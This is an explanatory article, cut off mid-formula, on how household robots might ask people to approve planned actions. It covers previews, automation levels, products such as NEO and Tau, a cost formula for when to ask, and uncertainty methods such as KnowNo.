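# Human approval of a household robot's planned actions: previews, confirmation steps and their limits

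## What an approval step is, and which home robots have one

Household robots include the familiar robot vacuums and newer machines with arms and hands that can in principle fold towels or load a dishwasher. An approval step is a point at which such a robot holds an action until a person approves it, rejects it or asks for a change. The person has to know what the robot is about to do to answer sensibly, so an approval step usually comes with a preview, which is any display of an intended action before it happens. A preview can be a plain sentence, a highlighted object on a phone screen, a path drawn over a picture of the room, a virtual robot acting out the movement, or a generated video.

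An approval step is meant to catch plans that would cause damage, injury or a result the user doesn't want. Approval steps are much older than home robots. Engineers described their basic forms in the 1970s for undersea machines, and airliner cockpits have long used them. They may not work in a kitchen, partly because people pay less attention to a prompt the more often they see it (psychologists call this habituation).

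Approval has become a practical question because people can now instruct robots in ordinary words. Engineers used to steer advanced robots by remote control or program them by hand, but now, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*, they can give a robot a goal and leave the rest to the machine. Someone who gives a robot a four-word instruction knows much less about what it will do than someone who has programmed its every movement.

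### From four words to a moving arm

For example, a user tells a household robot to "clear the dinner table" after a meal. The table has plates on it, a wine glass, and a half-full jug of water beside a laptop somebody left out.

The robot's software first has to turn those words and its camera images into a task plan, the ordered list of steps for the chore. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can produce this list. Here it might read: pick up the plates and put them in the bottom rack of the dishwasher; pick up the glass and put it in the top rack; carry the jug to the sink and empty it; leave the laptop alone. The user didn't spell out any of these steps. The water may have been meant for the fridge, or the glass may be crystal and not belong in a dishwasher.

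Each step then needs movement, and there are two quite different ways to get it. The older way is a motion plan, a path of the robot's body and arms through space that the software computes before anything moves. For 1X, the company that makes the humanoid NEO, the product page gives seven degrees of freedom for each arm (roughly, seven independent joints), so a motion plan for one arm is a set of seven joint angles that change over time:

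q(t) = (q₁(t), q₂(t), …, q₇(t)), for t from 0 to T

Here t is the time since the movement began and T is the time it ends. The planner tries many combinations of angles, discards those that would put the arm or its load inside a solid object, and joins some of the rest into a route. Because the whole route exists before the arm moves, software can draw it for a person to look at.

That check covers only what the planner represents. If the planner treats the jug as a solid cylinder, a route that tips the jug over the laptop can pass, since no solid objects touch. To rule that out, somebody has to add a limit on tilt or a rule that keeps liquids away from electronics.

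The newer way is a learned policy, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into short bursts of movement. In symbols:

(aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊ₖ) = π(oₜ, ℓ)

The network π takes the current images oₜ and the instruction ℓ and returns the next few movement commands, from aₜ to aₜ₊ₖ. The robot carries out some or all of them, takes new images and computes the next set. So when the hand closes on the jug's handle, the robot has not yet computed a route to the sink. A preview of the whole carry would need a prediction of the network's later commands, and that prediction could be wrong.

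Much of the recent progress has come from learned policies. Figure, a Californian robot company, tested its Helix 2.5 network on tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 homes that the robot had never seen. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for a version without pretraining on Figure's data about human behaviour. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out that these are company figures without independent peer review. They also don't separate minor failures, such as one towel left unfolded, from more serious ones, such as a lamp knocked to the floor. Still, users have some reason to want to preview the actions of a robot that fails to finish the task in more than 40% of trials.

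The last stage is the movement itself, when controllers adjust the motors far faster than anyone could answer a question. Much of the risk to the wine glass comes from the robot's grip during this stage. Vargas (2026) writes in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO's hands have touch sensing and force control, but that such hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

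An approval step can come at several points in this chain, and its position determines which mistakes the person can see. If the robot asks about the task plan ("plates, glass and jug to the kitchen, jug emptied, laptop stays?"), the person can notice the wrong rack and the wasted water, but not the route over the laptop. To reveal the route, the robot has to pause later, when the motion plan is ready, and show where the jug will travel. Neither pause reveals that the robot will grip the stem of a glass too hard.

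The robot can also take a middle course and pause before each object, which means three or four questions for this table. With a learned policy, it could even ask before every burst. If a burst lasts one second and the chore takes ten minutes (round numbers for illustration), that makes 600 questions, and clearing the table by hand would be quicker.

### Who has to act before the robot does

Product descriptions tend not to distinguish approval steps from other forms of human control. A useful way to tell them apart is to ask who has to act for the robot to move, and what happens if the person does nothing.

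| Form | What sets the robot moving | If the person does nothing | At the dinner table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | A yes to this particular action | The robot stays still | "Shall I carry the jug to the sink?" |
| Veto window | The end of a short delay without an objection | The robot goes ahead | "I'm taking the jug in five seconds" |
| Standing permission | A yes given earlier to a whole class of actions | The robot goes ahead | "You may always clear glasses and jugs" |
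| Stop button | The original instruction | The robot carries on | The user sees the jug tip and presses stop |

Only the first of these forms keeps the robot from acting when the user doesn't respond. If the user has gone to put a child to bed, a robot that needs a yes leaves the jug where it is, but a robot with a veto window goes ahead once the window runs out. A stop button is the most demanding form for the user, who has to be watching, recognise the problem and react before the water spills. Standing permission can cover situations the user didn't have in mind. Someone who said yes to clearing jugs was probably picturing an empty one on a bare table, but the permission also covers the half-full jug beside the laptop.

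The distinction between the top two rows goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 1978 study of remotely operated machines by Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank. They set out ten levels of automation, from a human who does the whole job to a computer that does it all and decides whether to tell anyone. At level 5, the computer selects an action and carries it out only if the human approves. At level 6, it tells the human in plenty of time to stop the action, which goes ahead unless the human does so. When Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the levels in 2000, they gave the human only a restricted time to veto at level 6, which is closer to how designers build veto windows.

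Standing permission and the stop button have no level of their own. Under a standing permission, the robot performs each action as it would at level 7 or higher, where the computer acts and at most reports afterwards, even though a person gave permission earlier. Parasuraman and his colleagues also noted that one machine can operate at different levels for different functions. A table-clearing robot might gather information with no human involvement, choose its task plan at level 5 and move its arms at level 7. Saying that a robot asks for approval is therefore not very informative without saying which functions need it.

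In his work on cockpit automation in the 1990s, the NASA researcher Charles Billings called the same pair management by consent, in which the automation may not act until the pilot agrees, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the pilot objects. Many Boeing airliners use management by consent for route changes. When a pilot enters a new route, the navigation display previews it as a dashed line, and the aircraft keeps to the old route until the pilot approves the change by pressing a key marked EXEC. An autopilot uses management by exception when it levels off by itself at the selected altitude, with a change on the display to alert the crew.

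The logic applies well enough in a home, but the circumstances are very different. A pilot has trained for the job and sits facing the display, often with a colleague who checks the entry, while a person who tells a robot to clear the table usually wants to stop thinking about the task.

### What a householder can approve in December 2026

There are not yet many home robots to examine. In its review of robot capabilities in 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI finds that robots are not commercially deployed for most household tasks, though they already navigate several cities to deliver food. The bank Barclays estimates that 15,000 humanoids were at work in 2025, 90% of them in industrial settings, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*.

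NEO is the best-known attempt to sell a humanoid robot to households. 1X announced it on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 for early access or $499 a month by subscription (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, *NEO Home Robot*, 2025). Owners can give it a list of chores, schedule them, or start one with a button or a spoken command. Scheduling a chore gives the robot standing permission to do it. For example, if an owner agrees on Sunday to have the living room tidied every weekday, that agreement also covers what the robot picks up on Thursday.

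For chores NEO doesn't know, 1X offers Expert Mode, in which one of its employees controls the robot remotely, known as teleoperation. According to Smartmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech account of the product, the owner schedules a session and, when it is due to start, lets the operator in with a voice command or through the phone app. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset, sees through the two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head and steers its movements. The light rings where the robot's ears would be glow in a different colour while the operator is connected.

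This is a fairly strict approval step, because no operator can connect without the owner's consent. But the owner approves the connection, not the individual actions. Once connected, the operator can decide whether to lift the jug by the handle or the rim, and which way to go around the laptop, without asking again. The coloured rings show who is controlling the robot, but not what it will do next.

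This matters more because Expert Mode is not only for rare emergencies. Fortune (2025) reported that NEO performed none of its tasks autonomously in an early test by the Wall Street Journal. Smartmania describes an early press trial in which a person in a headset controlled every movement; the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. 1X says that early owners will get basic autonomy and that the robot will learn more over time. An early owner may well need the operator for a table with a jug and a laptop on it.

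NEO has two further controls, which rule out certain places and tasks. Owners can mark places the robot must not enter, such as a bedroom or bathroom. This rule is crude, but it doesn't depend on the owner paying attention when the robot acts. The robot also won't clean a room it can't enter. 1X blocks cooking altogether at first, so owners aren't asked to approve it. Neither control helps at the dinner table, where the robot is allowed to be and the problem is one object standing next to another.

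As of February 2026, 1X's product page lists autonomy, scheduled expert sessions, voice control, an app for managing chores and monitoring the robot, and remote piloting by the owner with a headset. It doesn't list a preview of the next action or approval of single actions. Monitoring through the app helps somewhat, but it shows an action only once the robot has started it. In its launch announcement, 1X invites owners to schedule chores and "come back to a cleaner space", but its FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today*, tells users to "remain attentive during operation". An owner who has left for work can't be attentive enough to prevent an accident.

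It is unclear whether any paying customer has a NEO yet. Smartmania reports that 1X started production in Hayward, California, at the end of April 2026. It says employees had priority for the robots made in the first weeks, and some American customers were due to get theirs before the end of the year. Market Business News, writing after the middle of September, still described the delivery dates as company plans.

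Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, has got further into people's homes by selling cleaning visits and taking the robot away afterwards. Euronews (2026) reported that it had served more than 50 apartments and condominiums after about a month. By November it had completed a couple of hundred cleanings, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In December the service was still open only to selected applicants. A person operates each robot from a central location with help from AI, according to *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026).

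Accounts differ on how much of the work that person does. PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco* describes one trained operator controlling each robot in real time for the whole visit. CBS News describes technicians who supervise the AI and can step in when the robot gets stuck. But Alexander Koch, Tau's chief executive, told CBS that the robot doesn't know where to vacuum and that mostly humans direct this for now. His cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help. Newsit's *Ρομπότ στο Σαν Φρανσίσκο κάνει σκούπισμα, σφουγγάρισμα και το σπίτι «λαμπίκο»*, a Greek retelling of a Reuters report, lists loading and unloading a dishwasher among the tasks that need the operator. So at the dinner table, a Tau employee would be judging the jug, not the person who owns the laptop.

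Householders have their say mostly before the visit. The Gadgeteer's *Tau's $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that bedrooms and bathrooms are off limits unless the customer opts in. The customer can also exclude a room, a corner or a single glass cabinet, which allows finer limits than the room-sized examples for NEO. Tau rules out some work for everyone, including anything involving ladders or heavy furniture and, according to PYMNTS, medication or cash.

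An adult has to be at home during the visit, and anyone present can stop the cleaning at any point. But stopping ends the whole visit, and the customer loses the $30 fee unless Tau chooses to refund it, so it is an expensive way to object to a single action, such as handling a jug. The operator can talk to people in the room through the robot's speaker but can't hear them, because its microphones are off. If someone shouts a warning, the operator will notice only if the cameras catch a gesture. The operator can also put the robot into a "safety mode" that makes it lie down on the floor. Koch presents this as the remedy if anything goes wrong, but it suits a robot that has come too close to a person better than one holding a jug of water.

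The robot visited the MIT Technology Review reporter twice. On the first visit it struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left early; Weinzierl blamed heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went more smoothly, although the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Two visits are very little evidence, but they show that a robot can still knock things over when a human controls it using live cameras. A householder who had approved "wipe the counter" beforehand would be unlikely to have foreseen this. A preview helps with errors already in the plan, but clumsiness arises when the robot carries the plan out.

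Other companies are entering the same market, but there is less on record about what their customers control. The Gadgeteer mentions Gatsby, which said it had completed a fully autonomous humanoid clean in San Francisco in May 2026 for $150, and X Square Robot, which reportedly runs robots in Chinese homes alongside human cleaners. Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* reports that PrimeBOT, a Chinese maker, began handing personal robots to buyers in seven cities on 1 October, but the article is about production volume and describes no household chores. Roborock's Saros Z70, on sale since 2025, is a robot vacuum with a small folding arm that can pick only light things, such as socks, off the floor.

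Neither 1X's feature list nor the published accounts of Tau's terms describe a per-action preview for the householder. Figure's robot, which is not on sale, worked through its home trials without direct human intervention. A feature's absence from a product page is weaker evidence than its absence from a manual, and the app for 1X's robot, NEO, may show more than the company advertises. Leaving out a preview would be understandable, since these companies are selling freedom from chores and a robot that runs on a learned policy has no finished route to display. NEO may be a partial exception, because the 1X World Model, introduced in January 2026, generates a short video of the task before turning it into movement. However, 1X lists no feature that shows the owner that video and waits for approval.

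## Deciding which actions to ask about and how often

A company that wanted to add approval of single actions to a robot like NEO would first have to choose the actions. Asking about every burst of movement is impractical because it would take 600 questions for one dinner table, but if the robot never asked, the user would have no chance to stop it from tipping the jug over the laptop. Choosing how often to ask between those extremes mostly means weighing the burden of each question against the harm it might prevent, and a short formula can help with much of that comparison.

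### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the plan for an action has probability p of being bad, and carrying out a bad plan causes a loss L. If the robot never asks for approval, the average loss per action is p × L.

A robot that asks pays the cost of the interruption, c, every time. In return, the person refuses or corrects a share d of the bad plans (the catch rate) and lets the others through. The average cost of asking is therefore c + p × (1 − d) × L, and asking is cheaper than going ahead when

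p × L > c + p × (1 − d) × L

Subtracting p × (1 − d) × L from both sides leaves

p × d × L > c

In words, a question is worth asking when the loss it prevents on average is greater than the cost of the interruption.

The figures below, all assumed for illustration, apply this to the dinner table. A question takes 20 seconds of somebody's time, which costs about €0.08 at €15 an hour.

| Action | p | L | Loss prevented if d = 0.5 | Loss prevented if d = 0.05 |
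|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the wine glass | 0.02 | €40 | €0.40 | €0.04 |
| Move a plate | 0.01 | €5 | €0.025 | €0.0025 |
| Carry the jug past the laptop | 0.03 | €1,000 | €15 | €1.50 |

Asking about the glass is worthwhile if the person catches half of the bad plans, but not if they catch only one in twenty. The break-even catch rate is about 10%. Asking about the plate isn't worthwhile at any catch rate, because even a person who caught every bad plan would be spending €0.08 to save €0.05. Asking about the jug is worthwhile even if the person catches only three bad plans in a thousand.

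Applying the formula to each action separately would be a mistake, though, because the catch rate depends on how many other questions the person gets. If the robot also asks about four plates on the table, the extra questions cost €0.33 and prevent €0.10 of breakage, a net loss of €0.23. But if they also make the person less attentive, so that the catch rate for everything falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the question about the jug prevents €9 of damage instead of €15, a much larger loss of €6.

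People also refuse good plans. If the needless refusal rate is f and each needless refusal costs V, the condition for asking becomes

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × V

For the glass, V might be €1, the value of the four minutes it takes to wash it by hand, dry it and put it away. If the person refuses one good plan in ten, the right-hand side rises from €0.08 to about €0.18, and asking is still worthwhile. It stops being worthwhile if the person refuses about a third of good plans. The design of the preview affects this rate, since a preview that makes every plan look alarming will raise both d and f.

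The robot can also leave the glass for the person to wash by hand. On the figures above, going ahead costs €0.80 on average, asking costs €0.48 (assuming no needless refusals), and leaving the glass costs €1. If washing it by hand took one minute instead of four, leaving it would cost €0.25, less than either alternative, and the robot should then leave the glass alone without asking.

### Injury and damage that nobody can undo

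The formula works for glasses because a household breaks a few over the years and can treat them as a running cost. It goes wrong for injuries. Suppose a robot plans to carry a pan of boiling water past a toddler, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a scald, and somebody has been willing to price the scald at €1 million, so that p × L is €10. If the person at home taps yes almost without looking and catches only 0.5% of bad plans, a question prevents €0.05 of loss and costs €0.08. Under the formula, the robot should carry the pan without asking.

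That conclusion is absurd, and it comes from comparing only two options, asking the person and going ahead without asking. A low catch rate is a reason not to ask, but it doesn't justify going ahead. When someone could be injured and the person is unlikely to notice the danger, the robot shouldn't carry the pan until something other than the person's attention has made it safe, such as a lid, a different route or an empty room.

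A further problem is that nobody knows p for rare accidents in homes. After 300 trips with a hot pan and no accident, we can rule out only risks above about 1 in 100, by a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials). That is a thousand times the figure assumed above. Another problem is that the benefit and the harm fall on different people, since the adult who skips the question saves 20 seconds and the child gets the burn.

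So makers need a separate rule for these cases that applies before any calculation. Some kinds of action should always need human approval, however confident the robot is, and others should be banned. 1X's block on cooking and Tau's refusal to handle ladders or medication are examples of such bans.

Damage to property can be irreversible too. A shredded letter can't be recovered, whereas an owner can move a sock out of the wrong drawer in a few seconds, so there is little point in the robot asking before it puts socks away. Sometimes the designer can avoid the question by changing the action. A tidying robot could put doubtful papers in a box for a week instead of throwing them away, so that an owner who misses a document only has to look in the box.

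### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

To use the formula, a robot needs an estimate of p. It could ask the language model that wrote the task plan for a confidence score, but language models often report high confidence in wrong answers. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023), from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, proposed a method called KnowNo to address this problem. KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns unreliable confidence scores into a shortlist of options with a known error rate.

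KnowNo first has the language model write four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds a fifth, E, for "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. For the wine glass, the scores might be:

- A, top rack of the dishwasher: 0.50
- B, bottom rack: 0.05
- C, beside the sink for washing by hand: 0.30
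- D, leave it on the table: 0.10
- E, something else: 0.05

The scores mean little by themselves, so the developers calibrate them. They collect a few hundred example situations, 400 in KnowNo's case, and label the correct option in each. For each example, they calculate an error score, which is 1 minus the model's score for the correct option, and sort these error scores from smallest to largest. To be right 85% of the time, they take the error score at position 341, which is 0.85 × 401 rounded up. If that error score is 0.8, the robot keeps every option that the model scores at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 or more.

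For the glass, this leaves A and C. When more than one option remains, the robot asks the person to choose, so it would ask whether the glass should go in the top rack or beside the sink. If only one option remained, the robot would carry it out.

The guarantee requires the new situation to come from the same source as the examples. Its error score is then equally likely to land in any of the 401 places among theirs. The chance that it lands at or below position 341, which puts the correct option on the shortlist, is at least 341/401, or just over 85%. This holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate, though a worse model produces longer shortlists and more questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced Google's PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 in one test, the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%, and the planner still met its target.

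A chore with several steps needs a slightly different calibration, because each step affects what the robot sees next. Ren and colleagues scored each example chore by its worst step and calibrated on those scores, so that the guarantee covers the whole plan. They also adjusted the threshold slightly so that the guarantee would hold for 99% of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

KnowNo's guarantee is about plans, and it holds only if the home resembles the calibration examples, the description given to the language model lists the objects correctly, and the arm can do what the plan requires. The person must also answer correctly every time, which in the formula means a catch rate of 100% once the right option is on the shortlist.

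In an office kitchen experiment, a mobile robot had to interpret requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when one bowl was plastic and the other metal. The robot asked for help in 67% of cases and chose a correct plan in 87%, against a target of 85%. Without any help, it chose a correct plan in 62% of cases. Even with help, it completed only 76% of the tasks, because its arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan.

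The 62% figure is also a fair estimate of the result when approval becomes a habit. Without help, the robot always took its highest-scoring option, so a householder who always chose that option would get the same result and still have to answer the questions. Occasional mistakes matter less. If the person answered one question in ten wrongly, the guaranteed share of correct plans would fall from 85% to about 78%.

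With KnowNo, the robot also asked a lot of questions. In a second test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person, with a target of 75% correct plans. It needed help in 58% of steps and in 92% of the 50 trials. A simpler method of choosing the shortlist needed questions in 72% of steps to reach the same rate of correct plans. A robot that asks something during nine chores out of ten and still plans a quarter of them wrongly would be hard to sell, though real chores may be clearer than these tests, which were deliberately ambiguous.

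Calibration also takes time. Labelling 400 examples took the researchers about an hour and a half for single steps and four hours for longer chores. They suggest that a robot could collect such examples from its user at home. At €15 an hour, answering its questions would take up to €60 worth of the user's time before the guarantee starts to apply.

KnowNo doesn't account for the severity of an error, so it treats putting a plate in the wrong rack and putting a metal bowl in the microwave as equally serious. It identifies doubtful plans, but something else has to decide which of them matter. A maker could set a higher target success rate for dangerous objects, but would then need calibration examples for those objects.

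### What later methods have improved

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey published in September 2026, still describes the basic rule in the same form: an agent proceeds if it has one option and asks if it has several. It also describes later methods that separate an ambiguous request from a merely difficult one or revise a plan against explicit assumptions. Most of the work since 2023 has been on reducing the number of questions.

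One approach is to train the planner to keep wrong actions off the shortlist. In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) fine-tuned a small language model with an extra penalty for shortlists that contain both the right action and a wrong one. The model therefore learns to get the answer right first and to drop the alternatives afterwards. They tested it on 400 missions in a simulated grid world, such as fetching a coloured ball and putting it next to a key. With a 95% target, the model asked questions at 9.7% of steps, compared with 12.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, and 50% of missions involved no questions, up from 41%.

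Their results for other targets are more useful for a designer, because they show what extra reliability costs:

| Target | Steps with a question | Missions with no question | Missions with a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.0% | 92.2% | 97% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 70.3% | 97.6% |
| 96% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 99% |

Raising the target from 85% to 96% meant that 54 more missions per hundred involved a question and two fewer failed, or 27 more interrupted missions for each failure avoided. If each question costs €0.08 and each interrupted mission involves only one, the stricter target is worthwhile when a failure costs more than about €2.25. It would therefore make sense for wine glasses but not for socks. The number of interruptions per failure avoided could be quite different in a real home, because a grid world has only six possible actions and nothing to break. Wang and colleagues did, however,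 run some of the resulting plans on a small wheeled robot with an arm.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) attributes excessive asking to scores that separate right and wrong options poorly, which forces conformal prediction to keep long shortlists to meet its target. To improve the scores, the software first asks a vision-language model what the user might have meant, then which behaviour fits each meaning. For example, a user might tell the robot to put a block in the hole on the side of their dominant hand. If every movement the robot has considered goes to the right-hand hole, comparing those movements won't reveal any ambiguity, but a list of possible meanings will include the possibility that the user is left-handed. Separating the two questions reduced requests for help while keeping the correct option on the shortlist in most cases.

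A robot that asks only when it finds several plausible actions can still be wrong when it finds just one. In *DROM* (2026), a robot used conformal prediction to decide whether a spoken request matched one of its known skills. Requests that needed several skills in sequence were supposed to match none of them, so that the software would pass them to a language model for planning. Of 50 such requests, 40 worked as intended, but the other 10 each produced a single confident match. If a robot mistook a multi-step request like "Clear the dinner table" for one familiar movement, it would have no reason to ask, and the person would have no chance to object.

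### One yes for the visit or one for every object

A designer has to decide both which actions the robot asks about and how much each approval covers. The table shows what the main choices would mean for someone whose robot clears the dinner table every night for a year, assuming four steps per dinner and 20 seconds per question.

| What the yes covers | Questions in a year | Time | What the person can judge |
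|---|---|---|---|
| A session | 365 | 2 hours | Whether the robot should work tonight |
| A task plan | 365 | 2 hours | Which objects go where |
| Each step | 1,460 | 8 hours | Each object just before it moves |
| Only the glass and the jug | 730 | 4 hours | The two riskiest steps |
| Standing permission | 1 | 20 seconds | Only the situations that the person imagined beforehand |

Approval per session, as in 1X's Expert Mode, does not help with the jug. Approval per plan takes about the same amount of the person's time and shows them much more, although reading a whole plan properly probably takes longer than 20 seconds, and a mistake in the last line is easy to miss. Approval per step shows the person one object at a time, in its current position, but it quadruples the number of prompts, and the person is unlikely to give the thousandth prompt as much attention as the first.

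The formula suggests combining these approaches. Plates are never worth asking about, so the robot can have standing permission to clear them from the start. It can ask about the glass and the jug separately, and cover everything else in a short summary of the plan. Standing permission is safest when it includes the conditions that made it sensible ("clear jugs if they're empty"), and it should eventually expire.

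Long tasks also raise the question of how many steps to let pass between checks. In the 1990s, Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, worked out when a software assistant should act, ask or stay out of the way, using the same kind of expected-cost reasoning as the formula above. But his models deal with one decision at a time. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to tasks in which an early mistake spoils everything after it. The paper, first released in October 2025, is about software agents that shop online or edit pictures, so applying it to robots takes some care.

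In an initial study, eight people each supervised commercial agents on five tasks. When something went wrong, they nearly always saw that the result was wrong (confirmation), went back through the steps to find the first mistake (diagnosis), told the agent what to do instead (correction), and waited while it repeated the work from that point (redo). Seven of the eight disliked having to check only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said that in that case "I'd rather do it myself".

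The model puts a time on each part of the cycle. Suppose the person has just confirmed that everything up to step i is correct, and the next check comes after step j. If the times are the same for every step, the expected time that the person still has to spend is

T(i, j) = t_confirm + P(no error) × T*(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [(m − i) × t_diagnose + t_correct + (j − m + 1) × t_redo + T*(m − 1)]

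The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j, and T*(x) is the shortest expected time from step x to the end. The first term is the time the check takes. The second covers the case where there is no error and the agent carries on from j. The third covers each step where the first error could be. The person inspects every step up to that error, corrects it, waits for the agent to repeat the steps from m to j, and continues from there. If each step succeeds with probability a, the chance that the first error is at step m is a^(m−i−1) × (1 − a).

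Each check adds t_confirm to the total time, but checking less often leaves more steps to inspect and repeat after a mistake. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time. Zhou and colleagues give an example with five steps, in which each part of the cycle takes one unit of time. The agent's accuracy is 70% for the first two steps, 90% for the third and 85% for the last two. Once the first step is confirmed, the best schedule is to check after the second step and again after the third, then let the last two run together.

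To test this, they recruited 48 people from a university and gave each seven short tasks in a simulated environment. The tasks involved filling a shopping cart, editing images, or playing the cooking game Overcooked. The agents had a fixed accuracy of between 87.5% and 93% per step, and each task had 8 to 16 steps, so only about a third of runs would finish without an error. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks on the model's schedule and once with a single check at the end.

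With the scheduled checks, the average task took 228.86 seconds instead of 264.70, or 13.54% less time. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing. It depended heavily on where in the task the mistake occurred. Early errors took about 29% less time to deal with, errors in the middle only 2% less, and late errors 4.5% more. Each check was also 38% quicker on average because people had fewer steps to review. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the scheduled checks.

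The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of the seven tasks contained an error, and the seventh was there so that people wouldn't expect one every time. When an agent makes no mistakes, every additional check wastes time. The model also assumes that people recognise an error when they see one, but they failed to in five of the first study's 40 trials.

A more basic difference for a home robot is that these checks review finished work, whereas an approval step comes before the action. A software agent can return to an earlier step and try again, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. The model therefore suits reversible chores, such as sorting laundry into piles, where a robot could show the first few items and then continue alone if they were right. The results for early errors support that practice. For the glass, the redo time is infinite, so the only useful check is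 one before the robot touches it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time, and they name mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, as future work.

They also describe how such a system could ask less as it gains experience. It starts with a cautious estimate of each step's accuracy and updates it after every success or failure. This works well for common mistakes but is slow for rare ones. Say a robot starts with an estimate based on two broken glasses in a hundred, the 2% assumed earlier. With a catch rate of 0.5, asking about the glass stops being worthwhile when the risk falls to about 0.4%. The robot would have to move 380 glasses in a row without breaking one to bring its estimate that low, which would take more than a year at one glass a night.

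### What people say they want, and what a robot can learn from it

Householders may not agree with the formula's priorities. In Zhou and colleagues' study, one participant wanted frequent checks for an elaborate task such as planning a trip, but only a final check for buying groceries. Yet the agents often failed at the shopping task, which many people considered trivial. People judge whether a task needs checking by how important and difficult it seems, and they can misjudge the difficulty.

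Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people how much control they would feel they had over four kinds of household robot. On a five-point scale, their statistical model estimated ratings of 3.4 for a robot the user operated, 2.5 for one the user had taught by demonstration, 1.5 for a fully autonomous one, and about 1.4 for one a professional operated remotely. Participants who trusted the professional operator rated that last robot higher, at around 2.6. Overall, involving a third party reduced people's sense of control slightly more than autonomy did, which is a drawback for companies that rely on remote operators.

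Participants also ranked the robots for particular chores. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they mostly preferred the autonomous robot or the one they had taught. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, they overwhelmingly wanted to control the robot themselves and ranked the fully autonomous one last. Feeding the dog and playing board games with a sick mother fell in between, and some people liked the idea of a human operator for those. People wanted to be more involved when a chore seemed riskier, and when the helper was a robot rather than a person.

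This fits the idea of reserving questions for actions that could cause high losses. The result for the robot taught by its user also gives some support to standing permission, because people seem to keep much of their sense of control when they set the terms in advance. But the study was small, all of its participants were between 18 and 34, and they were reacting to descriptions. None of the four robots asked for approval before acting, so the study did not compare a robot that asks with one that doesn't. People who want to be involved in principle may also find repeated questions in one evening unbearable.

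Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, interviewed four people in their seventies and eighties about robotic furniture. The participants watched videos of a cabinet with motorised drawers and a cart that carries things around the home. They often asked for confirmation before a drawer closed and before the robot moved, but were more relaxed about drawers opening. One was happy for the right drawer to open as soon as they named an item. This distinction is sensible because a closing drawer can trap fingers.

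All four also wanted the cart to come by itself when their hands were full. This fits the formula quite well, despite the wish for confirmation before movement. Someone holding two bags of shopping can't easily tap a phone, so answering a question is unusually inconvenient and help is unusually welcome. One participant suggested a compromise in which the cart would announce where it was about to go. Four people watching videos can't establish what older adults in general want, but their responses show that the same person may want to be asked in one situation and not in another.

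A robot could learn such preferences instead of asking each time. *COMMET* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for cases in which people get in a robot's way, such as when it has to put an apple in the sink while someone is washing their hands there. The system distinguishes four types of conflict: the object is missing, a person is occupying the space, something is in the wrong state (such as a closed door or a full container), or another person tries to give the robot instructions.

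Before the robot starts work, the user answers 20 example scenarios, five for each type of conflict, by choosing one of four responses and rating the urgency on a three-level scale. If a person is at the sink, for example, the robot can wait, talk to the person, find another spot, or inform the user and wait for instructions. When a real conflict occurs, the system sends the user's five answers for that type to GPT-4o, which summarises the preferences and picks a response. Because asking the user is one of the options, someone who always wants to be consulted can say so once, in advance.

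At 20 seconds each, the 20 scenarios take less than seven minutes, and the user gets that time back after 20 avoided questions. But the answers may not carry over to new situations. In tests of conflict detection, the best version was right in 95% of normal situations but identified only 77% of the conflicts, and the robot can't apply a preference to a conflict it hasn't noticed. Li and colleagues leave users' ratings of GPT-4o's predicted choices to future studies, so it's hard to say how often those choices would match the user's own.

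Even good predictions would suit some questions better than others. If the robot wrongly infers that the owner likes glasses in the top rack, the owner can move them and correct the robot. But if it infers that the owner wouldn't mind the jug passing over the laptop, it has a standing permission that nobody gave, and asking there is worth €15 by the formula. The owner's answers may also affect people who never gave any. If the owner has ticked "talk to the person" for a busy sink and marked the matter as urgent, the person washing their hands has to deal with the robot.

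## Producing a preview that matches what the robot will do

In the formula, a question about carrying the jug past the laptop prevented €15 of damage on average, on the assumption that the user caught half of the bad plans. But even an attentive user can't catch a fault that the preview doesn't show. It helps to split the catch rate into two factors:

d = s × r

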